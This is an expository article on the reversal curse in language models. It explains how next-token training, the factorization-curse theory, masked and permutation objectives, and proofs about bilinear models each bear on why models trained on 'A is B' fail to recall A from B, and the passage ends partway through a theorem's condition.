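# Next-token training objectives as the cause of the reversal curse

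## The reversal curse and the training objective blamed for it

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in language models. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, although it answers well when given A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their best-known example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise but failed to identify Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

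Throughout, A is the entity that the training sentence names first and B is the one it names second, so the reverse question gives B and asks for A. "A is B" is shorthand for the fact the sentence states. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that what matters is whether a model can answer a sensible question whose answer follows from the fact, whatever the exact wording.

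The most common explanation for the reversal curse is the next-token training objective. The model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to predict B from A but not A from B.

### What next-token training computes

The sentence "Twain is Clemens" states that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For this example, we can assume that each of the three words is one token.

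After the text "Twain is", the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier continuation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp \ell(y\mid x)}{\sum_{v}\exp \ell(v\mid x)}$$

$x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate for the next token, $\ell$ is the logit, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only our three tokens and all three logits were 0, each token would have probability 1/3. Raising the logit of "Clemens" to 2 would increase its probability to about 0.79.

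Cross-entropy, the penalty for a prediction, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, it falls from 1.10 to 0.24 as the probability of "Clemens" rises from 1/3 to 0.79.

Training reduces this penalty by gradient steps. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them). A step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. With all three probabilities at 1/3, the step pushes the logit of "Clemens" up with strength 2/3 and the other two down with strength 1/3 each.

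The step changes the logits only indirectly, by changing parameters that also produce the logits for every other text. A step taken on "Twain is" can therefore also shift the predictions after "Clemens is". Much of the dispute over the reversal curse is about whether it shifts them usefully.

Most large language models use an architecture called a transformer, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. Their architecture also includes a causal mask, a rule that blocks attention to later positions. At the word "is", the model can use "Twain" and "is" but not "Clemens". Without the mask, the model could lower its loss by copying the correct answer from the input.

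Adding up the penalties over the sentence gives the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{Twain})-\log p(\text{is}\mid\text{Twain})-\log p(\text{Clemens}\mid\text{Twain is})$$

Only the last term connects the two names, and it is the probability of "Clemens" given "Twain". Answering the reverse question requires a high value of $p(\text{Twain}\mid\text{Clemens is})$, which is not in the sum. "Twain" is a prediction target (a token whose probability the loss scores) only once, at the start, where the model has no context to predict it from, so that term can only teach the model how often texts begin with "Twain".

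*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) applies the same analysis to a sequence of two tokens. It treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure, in which a model trained on one ordering of tokens does not represent the same joint distribution under a different ordering.

Longer texts also train the model to predict B from A but not A from B, as long as A always comes before B. But a biography that mentions Twain, then Clemens, then Twain again trains the model to predict "Twain" from a context that includes "Clemens". Berglund and colleagues note that both orders of a fact often appear in a single document, so ordinary training data is only partly one-directional.

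### The founding experiments

Berglund and colleagues used fictitious people to control which facts were in the models' training data. They had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

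The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these documents, which means that they continued the training of models that already existed. They tested the results with new phrasings in both orders. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer at these rates:

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
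|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The two rows together rule out a simple alternative, that names are just hard to recall. The model produced names almost perfectly when they had come second in training. It never produced the names that had come first. (The 50% for descriptions partly reflects the scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

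Exact-match scoring could miss partial learning if the correct name had become more probable but was not yet the top answer. The team therefore also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They did this for the name-first facts in twelve fine-tuning runs, three for each model size, and found no significant difference in any run with either of two statistical tests. The correct name averaged slightly lower than the random one in eleven of the runs, though this means little because the runs share the same thirty facts. The comparison gives no sign of a weak reverse association that exact-match scoring missed.

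More data did not help either. With 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model reached 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Other training settings and a different model, Llama-7b, gave the same pattern. Fine-tuning on a few dozen made-up facts differs from the original training on a vast corpus, so the results may not apply there. Berglund and colleagues partly address this by citing concurrent work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and also found a complete failure in reverse.

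The celebrity test used real people and no fine-tuning. The team took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child–parent pairs. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, counting a pair as solved if any of ten attempts was right. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 28%.)

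This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the list contained only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, which in itself widens the gap. GPT-4 may also have learned in later training to withhold details about private individuals. The team tested this last possibility on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and found the same asymmetry. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3, and found that reverse questions were still harder than direct ones.

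In another test, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then put a statement in the prompt and asked for it in the other order. Accuracy was 100% for every model size in both directions, except for one score of 96.67% for the smallest model. The models can therefore reverse a fact in the prompt, and the failure is in retrieving a fact stored in their parameters. For that reason, the term "reversal curse" covers only cases in which the fact is absent from the prompt.

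### From a sketch to an explanation

Berglund and colleagues mostly left the cause for others to explain, but offered a brief conjecture. A gradient step on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. It would make sense for the same step to add information about A to the representation of B. But they call the step "myopic" because it depends on the logits for B given A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

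"The Reversal Curse" notes that its conjecture does not rule out a "meta-learning" story, in which next-token training leads a model to store facts symmetrically. Ordinary text states many facts in both orders, so a model that stored them symmetrically would predict the second statement better after learning from the first. Over a whole corpus, training could therefore favour symmetric storage even though no single step accounts for later text. The paper's experiments found no sign of this in the models tested, but the next-token loss does not by itself rule it out in others.

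Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, turned the sketch into an explicit hypothesis that when A consistently precedes B in the data, next-token training raises $p(B\mid A)$ but does not guarantee an increase in $p(A\mid B)$. They called the objective one of possibly many contributing factors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, described the objective-based account as the prevailing one but argued that it is incomplete.

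In its full form the account makes three claims:

1. Next-token training gives no direct signal for the reverse question.
2. The absence of that signal is enough to cause the failure.
3. Changing the objective, so that the model also predicts earlier tokens from later ones, cures it.

When a text always names A before B, it follows from the loss, without any experiment, that training on that text gives no direct signal for predicting A from B. The claim is limited to direct signal because a gradient step on one prediction also changes others through the shared parameters.

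The lack of a loss term for reversed facts does not show that next-token training causes the reversal curse. Language models answer many questions that no training example posed in that form, so the missing term cannot by itself explain why this generalization fails when others succeed. The causal claim would be weaker if a model trained only on next-token prediction could learn to reverse the tested facts without seeing their reversals in training.

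A remedy for the reversal curse can work without revealing the whole cause, and it may work for a reason other than the one proposed. Jeon and colleagues raise this difficulty for masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from a B on its right, but in the reverse question B is on the left. Masked training therefore supplies a signal that next-token training lacks, but for a slightly different prediction from the one the test requires. The remedy also seems to be partial. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained by masking, cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persist even when attention runs in both directions.

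### Four factors easily confused with the objective

Changing the training objective usually means changing other things too. When Kitouni and colleagues compared objectives, they used GPT-2 and Mistral for next-token prediction and BERT, a different type of network, for standard masked prediction. They could separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture only because they also ran every objective on one architecture and got consistent results. The effects of four factors in particular can be mistaken for effects of the objective.

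The causal mask is the factor most likely to be mistaken for the next-token objective, since the two nearly always occur together. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) separated them in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They kept the mask and the next-token loss, but placed before each training sentence a copy with some of its tokens blanked out, and computed the loss only on the intact sentence. When the blanks cover A, the copy still shows B, so the model has to predict A at the start of the intact sentence with B already in its context. On invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 45%. A model with a causal mask can therefore learn to recall facts in reverse if it is trained to predict A from a context that contains B.

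A model's parameterization is the way its parameters combine to produce its logits. If a model is just a table with one cell for each ordered pair of tokens, training on "Twain is Clemens" raises the value in the cell from Twain to Clemens but doesn't change the cell from Clemens to Twain. If the table is symmetric, so that both pairs share one cell, the model learns both directions from the same data and loss.

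In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved for simplified models that training strengthens the weight from A to B without strengthening the one from B to A. They attribute this asymmetry to both the loss function and "the optimization space of model parameters". Forcing symmetry would not be a good general remedy because, as Zhu and colleagues argue against symmetric loss functions, a model that learned "John is tall" would also learn "tall is John".

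Regularization influences a model's parameters independently of its prediction errors. Its most common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Kim and colleagues trained 27 copies of one transformer on sentences about invented families, varying only the weight decay and the random seed. For half of the families, they left out all statements about who someone's mother or father was but kept those about sons and daughters. All 27 models fitted the training data perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, they did badly on the missing facts; at higher settings, some runs got nearly all of them right and others still failed. The objective was identical in every run, so it cannot account for the difference. However, the training data stated relations in both directions for the other half of the families, so the result does not extend to a corpus that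 never shows a reversal.

The remaining factor is the order of words in the data, since next-token loss has no preferred direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that reversing every text in a corpus, along with the causal mask, yields the same training problem up to a relabelling of tokens, under idealized assumptions about how text is split and positions are encoded. The paper contains no experiments, and its theorem concerns reversing a whole corpus, whereas the reversal curse concerns single facts that a corpus states in only one order. Still, it locates the source of the asymmetry, which is that a left-to-right loss trains the model in whatever order the text has. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed with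 names and other chosen phrases kept intact. Performance on reversal tasks improved greatly, even though the models were still trained to predict the next token. Any claim that the objective causes the curse is therefore about that objective applied to text in which A comes first.

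## The argument from probability: one joint distribution, many orderings

A language model gives a probability to every possible text, so it defines a joint distribution over tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into a product with one factor per token. For two tokens there are two ways to do this:

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

$x_1$ is the token in the first position and $x_2$ the token in the second. Each product is a factorization. The one on the left predicts the tokens in reading order, and the one on the right predicts the second token before the first. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ factorizations, one for each order of prediction, which makes 6 for three tokens and more than three million for ten. If $\sigma(t)$ is the position predicted at step $t$, then for every ordering $\sigma$:

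$$\log p(\mathbf x)=\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})$$

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the product of a text's conditional token probabilities is the same in every order. Each conditional probability is the joint probability of the tokens so far, including the new one, divided by the joint probability without it. Multiplying these ratios cancels everything except the probability of the whole text.

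The individual terms can still differ a lot between orderings. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of the 81 multiplication facts from 1×1 to 9×9. In reading order, the cross-entropy of "3×4=12" is about 2.2 for each factor and zero for the product, which is certain once the factors are known. Backwards, it is 1.91 for the final 2, 1.10 for the 1, 1.39 for the 4 and zero for the 3. The total is about 4.4 in both orders, but the difficulty is distributed differently across the tokens.

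A true distribution satisfies these equalities automatically. The theory of Kitouni and colleagues starts from the observation that a trained model may not. In their definition, a model $p_\theta$ suffers from the factorization curse if, for some ordering $\sigma$ other than its training ordering $\sigma_0$,

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\neq\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)}\mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

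The model may be optimal on $\sigma_0$ and poor on $\sigma$. The reversal curse is the case in which the model must predict A after B under the neglected ordering $\sigma$.

### A perfect model with an undetermined answer

Suppose half the texts in a corpus are "Ann pilot" and half are "Bea baker", and each word is one token. A perfect left-to-right model starts a text with "Ann" or "Bea" with probability 1/2 each. It then continues "Ann" with "pilot" and "Bea" with "baker" with probability 1. Its average loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ per text. No model can achieve a lower average loss, because the first token is equally likely to be "Ann" or "Bea".

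Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around:

$$p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{pilot})=\frac{p(\text{pilot}\mid\text{Ann})\,p(\text{Ann})}{p(\text{pilot}\mid\text{Ann})\,p(\text{Ann})+p(\text{pilot}\mid\text{Bea})\,p(\text{Bea})}=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1$$

The model's own probabilities therefore imply that the pilot is Ann. But a user who wants the answer types "pilot" and reads the next token. No training text begins with "pilot", so the loss never includes that prediction. A model can reach the minimum loss of 0.69 whether it always continues "pilot" with "Ann", always continues it with "Bea" or picks one of the two names at random.

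Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data from the same source would not settle it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that this holds for any left-to-right model's continuations of a prompt that has probability zero in the training distribution. They also demonstrate it with a small transformer trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's. When given prompts such as "abaa", which cannot occur in that language, the model produced completed strings with equal numbers of the two letters in 43.7% of cases on average. Two more models, trained with an extra loss term to complete such prompts in either a helpful or a harmful way, reached the same test loss but scored very differently on this check.

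In real corpora, unlike in the example, some texts will mention the pilot before Ann. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that are merely rare, because a model can be wrong about them and still have a nearly perfect loss. If a model has to predict the name in one text in a million, giving the right name a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1 raises its average loss by only about seven millionths.

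The next-token objective thus leaves the reverse answer undetermined. That answer could instead depend on the path optimization takes, how the model shares parameters between predictions, or the other texts in the data. These factors may favour the right answer. Reizinger and colleagues' trained transformer often balanced the letters, although nothing in its loss required this, while an untrained one never did.

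In their derivation, Kitouni and colleagues conclude only that a good left-to-right fit "does not necessarily" give a good fit in the other order, but in their abstract they call the curse "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". Probability theory supports the first claim, but the second, stronger claim also requires an explanation of which of the equally good models gradient descent finds.

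### What the definition compares

The definition of the factorization curse is difficult to apply to an ordinary GPT-style model because it uses $p_\theta(x_1\mid x_2)$, the probability of the first token given the second. A causal model predicts each position only from the positions before it, so it has no output for this probability.

If we compute the missing quantity from the model's joint distribution by Bayes' rule, as in the example above, the two sides of the definition always agree, because every joint distribution obeys the chain rule, and so no causal model could have the curse.

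The calculation does show that the model stores the reverse fact in a form that is hard to use. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) works this out for recalling the line before a given line of the US national anthem. This requires scoring every possible earlier text $s$ to find the one with the highest $p(\text{given line}\mid s)\,p(s)$. Two candidate names would take only two evaluations, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token names. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) gives the general rule that an autoregressive model can answer a query efficiently only if the known tokens come first in its order.

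Tests of the reversal curse instead use $x_2$ as the prompt. This puts "Pilot" in the first position and "Ann" in the second, which is a different event from the one in the definition. That event has probability zero in the two-text corpus, so the true distribution has no value for the model to get wrong. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that a reverse question is only approximately a reordering, but they assume that the differences, such as the question's added words, generally matter little.

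The definition applies literally to models that can be told which position to predict. *XLNet* (2019), a language model trained on permuted orders, changes the order of prediction but keeps each token's original position. It can therefore compute the probability of the first token given the second, and its probabilities for the same text can differ between orderings. Even for these models, requiring exact equality is too strict, since any trained network will miss it by some small margin. The useful part of the definition is its remark that a model may predict well in one order and poorly in another.

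For causal models, the factorization curse is best understood as an analogy. The argument that training leaves the answer undetermined still holds despite the objection, because it requires only that a reverse question give the model a context in which training never scored its predictions.

### Where the direction comes from

If each text in the two-text corpus were reversed, giving "pilot Ann" and "baker Bea", the same loss would teach the model to predict "Ann" from "pilot" but leave its prediction of "pilot" from "Ann" undetermined.

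In a position paper without experiments, Sahasrabudhe proves that this symmetry is exact under two assumptions. The first is that a tokenizer trained on the mirrored corpus yields the same tokens in mirrored order, apart from their labels. The second is that the model encodes relative positions or can flip its position numbers. The proof mirrors the causal mask along with the text, so the model predicts each token from the same context as before.

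This makes the theorem hard to dispute but limited. The paper also predicts that learning curves for forward and reversed text will be indistinguishable, which does not follow if the mask is unchanged. A left-to-right model trained on mirrored text has to learn different conditional probabilities, as in the multiplication example. Only the lowest achievable loss is sure to be the same, because it equals the entropy of the data (the average unpredictability of a text) for every ordering.

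In practice, models reach similar but not equal losses in the two directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 405 million parameters on forward and reversed text. The final losses were 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards for English, and 2.788 and 2.862 for French. Luo and colleagues argue that several earlier comparisons were flawed, for instance because they retrained the tokenizer on reversed text. They avoided these problems when training 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, and still found a small advantage for forward text, which grew with model size. Models trained on scrambled token orders did much worse than those trained in either direction.

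A difference in loss of under 3% cannot explain an accuracy that falls from nearly 100% to zero when a question is reversed. The direction of the reversal curse must come from the combination of the loss and the order of the data. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters only from right to left and report that this resolves the reversal curse. By the probability argument, it should only reverse the curse's direction, because such a model gets a training signal for A given B but not for B given A.

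### Names of several tokens

It might seem enough to train on every text twice, forwards and with its tokens reversed. Kitouni and colleagues argue that this fails once a name has more than one token. Suppose the text is "Ann Lee pilot", with three tokens:

| Order of prediction | Probabilities that training raises |
|---|---|
| Reading order: Ann, Lee, pilot | p(Ann), p(Lee given Ann), p(pilot given Ann, Lee) |
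| Tokens reversed: pilot, Lee, Ann | p(pilot), p(Lee given pilot), p(Ann given pilot, Lee) |
| Reverse question: pilot, Ann, Lee | p(pilot), p(Ann given pilot), p(Lee given pilot, Ann) |

A model trained on the first two orders has learned to follow "pilot" with "Lee", the end of the name. But an answer in normal English has to start with "Ann", and neither training order includes the probability of "Ann" given "pilot" alone.

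Golovneva and colleagues supply the missing order, "pilot Ann Lee", with entity-preserving reversal, which uses an entity detector to keep names intact. This requires knowing in advance which tokens belong together. Kitouni and colleagues wanted an objective that doesn't need this knowledge, so they train on all orderings.

### From all orderings to random masks

Imagine a model that draws one of the $D!$ orderings at random and then predicts the tokens in that order. The probability it gives to a text is the average of the products for the separate orderings. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The average penalty over all orderings is therefore an upper bound on $-\log p(\mathbf x)$, and this bound is the permutation loss:

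$$\mathcal L_{\text{perm}}=-\mathbb E_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})$$

$\mathbb E_\sigma$ is the average over all orderings. For "Ann pilot" the loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{perm}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log p(\text{Ann})+\log p(\text{pilot}\mid\text{Ann})\big]-\tfrac12\big[\log p(\text{pilot})+\log p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{pilot})\big]$$

The lowest possible loss is still $\log 2$, but a model now reaches it only if $p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{pilot})=1$. If a model splits the probability equally between the two names, its loss is higher by $\tfrac12\log 2\approx 0.35$. Lv and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about GLM, a language model trained to fill in blanks, whose loss implicitly includes the probability of A given B.

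A long text has too many orderings to go through them all, but the permutation loss can be rewritten as a form of masked prediction. Kitouni and colleagues follow the derivation in *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021).

First, replace the sum over the $D$ steps by $D$ times the average over a randomly chosen step $t$. At that step the model sees $t-1$ tokens, and $D-t+1$ are still hidden. Since all orderings are equally likely, each hidden token is equally likely to be the next one. The penalty for the next token can therefore be replaced by the average penalty over all hidden tokens:

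$$\mathcal L_{\text{perm}}=-\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\mathbb E_{t}\,\frac{D}{D-t+1}\sum_{k\in\sigma(\ge t)}\log p(x_k\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})$$

If the network's prediction depends on which tokens are visible and not on the order in which they were revealed, the ordering now matters only because it determines which tokens are visible and which are hidden. Training then amounts to choosing how many tokens to hide, uniformly from 1 to $D$, hiding that many at random, and predicting them all from the rest. Hoogeboom and colleagues compare this to training $D$ versions of BERT at once, each with a different number of hidden tokens.

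The last step replaces the number of hidden tokens by a masking rate. Draw a rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hide each token independently with probability $r$. The chance of hiding exactly $m$ of the $D$ tokens is

$$\binom{D}{m}\int_0^1 r^m(1-r)^{D-m}\,dr=\frac{1}{D+1}$$

This is the same for every $m$, so uniform-rate masking (MLM-U) gives each number of hidden tokens the same weight as the permutation loss does. If each example's penalties are averaged over its hidden tokens, the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Liao, Jiang and Liu (2020) proved this equivalence in *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order*, well before anyone named the reversal curse. Masked diffusion models are trained on the same objective, and *Set Diffusion* (2026) extends the connection to orderings that are not equally likely.

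The equivalence holds for "Ann pilot". Hiding both tokens gives the terms for $p(\text{Ann})$ and $p(\text{pilot})$, and hiding one at a time gives the two conditional probabilities. These are the four terms of the permutation loss.

As Jeon and colleagues point out, the new term trains the model to predict "Ann" when "pilot" is to the right of the name, but the reverse question puts "pilot" on the left. The new term therefore also leaves the answer to the reverse question undetermined, unless learning carries over from one arrangement to the other.

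### Why a fixed masking rate should fall short

BERT also predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, but it hides a fixed 15% of the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons why this should not be enough. A name may have more tokens than are hidden, so part of it always stays visible as a clue. And a model trained with 85% of each text visible may do badly when it has to write an answer from a short prompt.

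The first reason can be put in numbers. Take a text made up of a three-token name and a one-token B. To produce the name from B, the model needs practice at three predictions. The table shows how often random masking produces exactly the right pattern for each of them, if it hides every token independently:

| Masking rate | First name token, from B alone | Second, from B and the first | Third, from B and the first two |
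|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 40% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 85% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% |

The model gets little training in starting the name if the masking rate is low, or in finishing it if the rate is high. Kitouni and colleagues write that the signal is "never" there when a name is longer than the masked span. This is true if the number of masked tokens is fixed below the length of the name, but if each token is masked independently, the signal is only rare.

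The table also shows that a moderate rate is no worse than a uniform one for such a short name. With an eight-token name, however, a 40% rate would hide the whole name and leave B visible in only 0.04% of examples, compared with 1.1% for a uniform rate. If a 40% rate fails on short names, the cause must be the second reason or something outside the theory.

### What the theory predicts

The bare probability argument predicts very little, because an undetermined answer may turn out right. Kitouni and colleagues test a stronger hypothesis, that a model recalls a fact reliably only in the orders its objective covers. Several predictions follow:

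1. Left-to-right models should fail on reverse questions however large they are and however often they see the fact in its original order, since neither adds the missing term. Coda-Forno and colleagues later found, in line with this, that reversal requires a training signal in which A is a prediction target.
2. Training on reversed tokens should help with one-token names and fail with longer ones. Reversal that keeps names intact should work for both.
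3. Masking at a fixed low rate should do badly on long names, and uniform-rate masking should work in both directions.
4. The failure should extend beyond reversed sentences to any question that runs from later text to earlier text. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database that lists each soccer player's name before their attributes. A model could memorize it perfectly and still invent names when asked for players of a certain nationality who play in a certain position.
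5. Any-order training should be harder. Predicting the next word of a novel is much easier than predicting its last word from a few scattered ones, and the any-order objective includes both kinds of task.

Work on topics other than reversal already offers some evidence for the last prediction. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) compared the two objectives on the same small GPT-2 architecture and found that the model trained with the any-order objective learned more slowly at first. *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) argues that language is easiest to model from left to right, and that training on every order therefore wastes capacity on worse orders.

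Liao and colleagues' results are more mixed. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for word-by-word prediction in reading order. Lower perplexity is better. On long Wikipedia articles, their uniform-rate model scored 19.3 and a GPT model trained in the same way scored 21.2. On single sentences from news text, GPT scored 24.3 and the better of their two versions scored 35.2. They suspect that the padding added to short sentences interfered with the masked model.

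## Proofs that next-token updates strengthen only the forward association

Many models can fit one-directional text perfectly but give different answers to the reverse question. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of these models gradient descent produces for two architectures simple enough to analyse mathematically. In both, training on "A is B" raises the effective weight from A to B, which measures how strongly the input A raises the score of the output B. The training barely changes the effective weight from B to A. They call this weight asymmetry and consider it a core reason for the reversal curse.

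### One training step in a bilinear model

The simpler model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has an embedding, which here is a fixed vector of $d$ numbers, and the only trainable parameters are the entries of a $d\times d$ matrix $\Theta$. If $x$ and $y$ stand for the embeddings of two tokens, the logit of $y$ after $x$ is

$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^\top\Theta\,y$$

The formula is linear in each embedding separately, hence the name "bilinear". A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the pair "x y" changes the matrix by

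$$\Delta\Theta=\eta\,x\,(y-\bar v)^\top,\qquad \bar v=\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,v$$

$\bar v$ is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's current probability for each token after $x$. The step moves the prediction after $x$ away from this average and towards $y$.

The same step can change other predictions too. For any input $u$ and any output $w$, the logit changes by

$$u^\top\Delta\Theta\,w=\eta\,(u\cdot x)\,\big((y-\bar v)\cdot w\big)$$

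The factor $u\cdot x$ is the overlap between the new input $u$ and the training input $x$. For the forward question, the input is $x$, so the overlap is about 1. For the reverse question, the input is $y$, so the overlap is $x\cdot y$. If the two embeddings are orthogonal, this is 0, and the step changes no prediction after $y$.

The easiest case to calculate has one-hot embeddings, in which each token has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. $\Theta$ is then a table with one row for each input token and one column for each output token. Suppose the vocabulary is "Twain", "Clemens", "Eliot" and "Evans" (George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans). All entries of $\Theta$ start at 0, so every token has probability 0.25 after every other. One step of size 1 on "Twain Clemens" gives this table:

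| Input | Twain | Clemens | Eliot | Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Clemens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eliot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward probability rises from 0.25 to

$$p(\text{Clemens}\mid\text{Twain})=\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75}+3e^{-0.25}}\approx 0.475$$

The row for "Clemens" still contains only zeros, so $p(\text{Twain}\mid\text{Clemens})$ stays at 0.25. A second step raises the forward probability to about 0.646, and further steps bring it as close to 1 as desired, without changing the row for "Clemens". Training on both "Eliot Evans" and "Evans Eliot" would not change that row either. These sentences are examples of a reversal, but they change only the rows for "Eliot" and "Evans".

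Embeddings in real models overlap a little. If every pair of embeddings in the example had an overlap of 0.1, the step on "Twain Clemens" would slightly weaken the reverse association, lowering the probability of "Twain" after "Clemens" from 0.25 to about 0.244. The probability of "Clemens" after "Clemens" would rise to about 0.267, because "Clemens" partly resembles "Twain" as an input and the model has learned to put "Clemens" after "Twain".

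### How slowly the reverse loss falls

Zhu and colleagues prove their theorems for embeddings that are nearly orthogonal. They draw each embedding coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each vector then has a length of about 1, and the inner product of two different vectors typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$.

The setup has $n$ pairs of tokens $(x_i,y_i)$, such as authors and their books, drawn from a vocabulary of $m$ tokens. The training data contain both orders of every pair except the first, which appears only as $(x_1,y_1)$. The test is whether the model can predict $x_1$ from $y_1$. The training loss $\mathcal L$ is the average over the $2n-1$ training sequences, and the test loss is $\mathcal L^{\text{rev}}=-\log p(x_1\mid y_1)$. The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

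Theorem 1 compares how far the two losses fall. Let $r(t)$ be the fraction of the initial training loss that remains at time $t$, and $r_{\text{rev}}(t)$ the same fraction for the reverse loss. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, if $d$ is large enough and the initial entries of $\Theta$ are small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r_{\text{rev}}(t)\ge r(t)^{\epsilon}\qquad\text{at every time } t\ge 0$$

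A smaller exponent brings the right-hand side closer to 1. With $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, when the training loss has dropped to a millionth of its initial value, the reverse loss is still at least 87% of its initial value.

The theorem follows from separate bounds on the training loss and the reverse loss. The training loss falls at least as fast as $1/(1+t/k)$, where the constant $k$ depends on the number of pairs, the vocabulary size and the initial loss. The reverse loss can change only through the overlaps between embeddings, because $y_1$ is never the input of a training sequence. Since these overlaps are small, the reverse loss falls no faster than $1/(1+t/k)^{\epsilon}$.

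Theorem 2 turns this into a statement about absolute loss levels. For any training loss $c$, however small, and any reverse loss $C$ below $\log(m/2)$, if $d is large enough, the reverse loss is with high probability still above $C$ when the training loss first reaches $c$. The limit $\log(m/2)$ is the loss of a model that gives the right answer a probability of $2/m$, twice chance. The model can therefore learn its training data almost perfectly while its reverse answer stays close to a random guess.

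The weak point of both theorems is the size of "large enough". For Theorem 1 the condition is

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{10^6\,n^4m^2\log^4(2m)\,\log(64m^2n^2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

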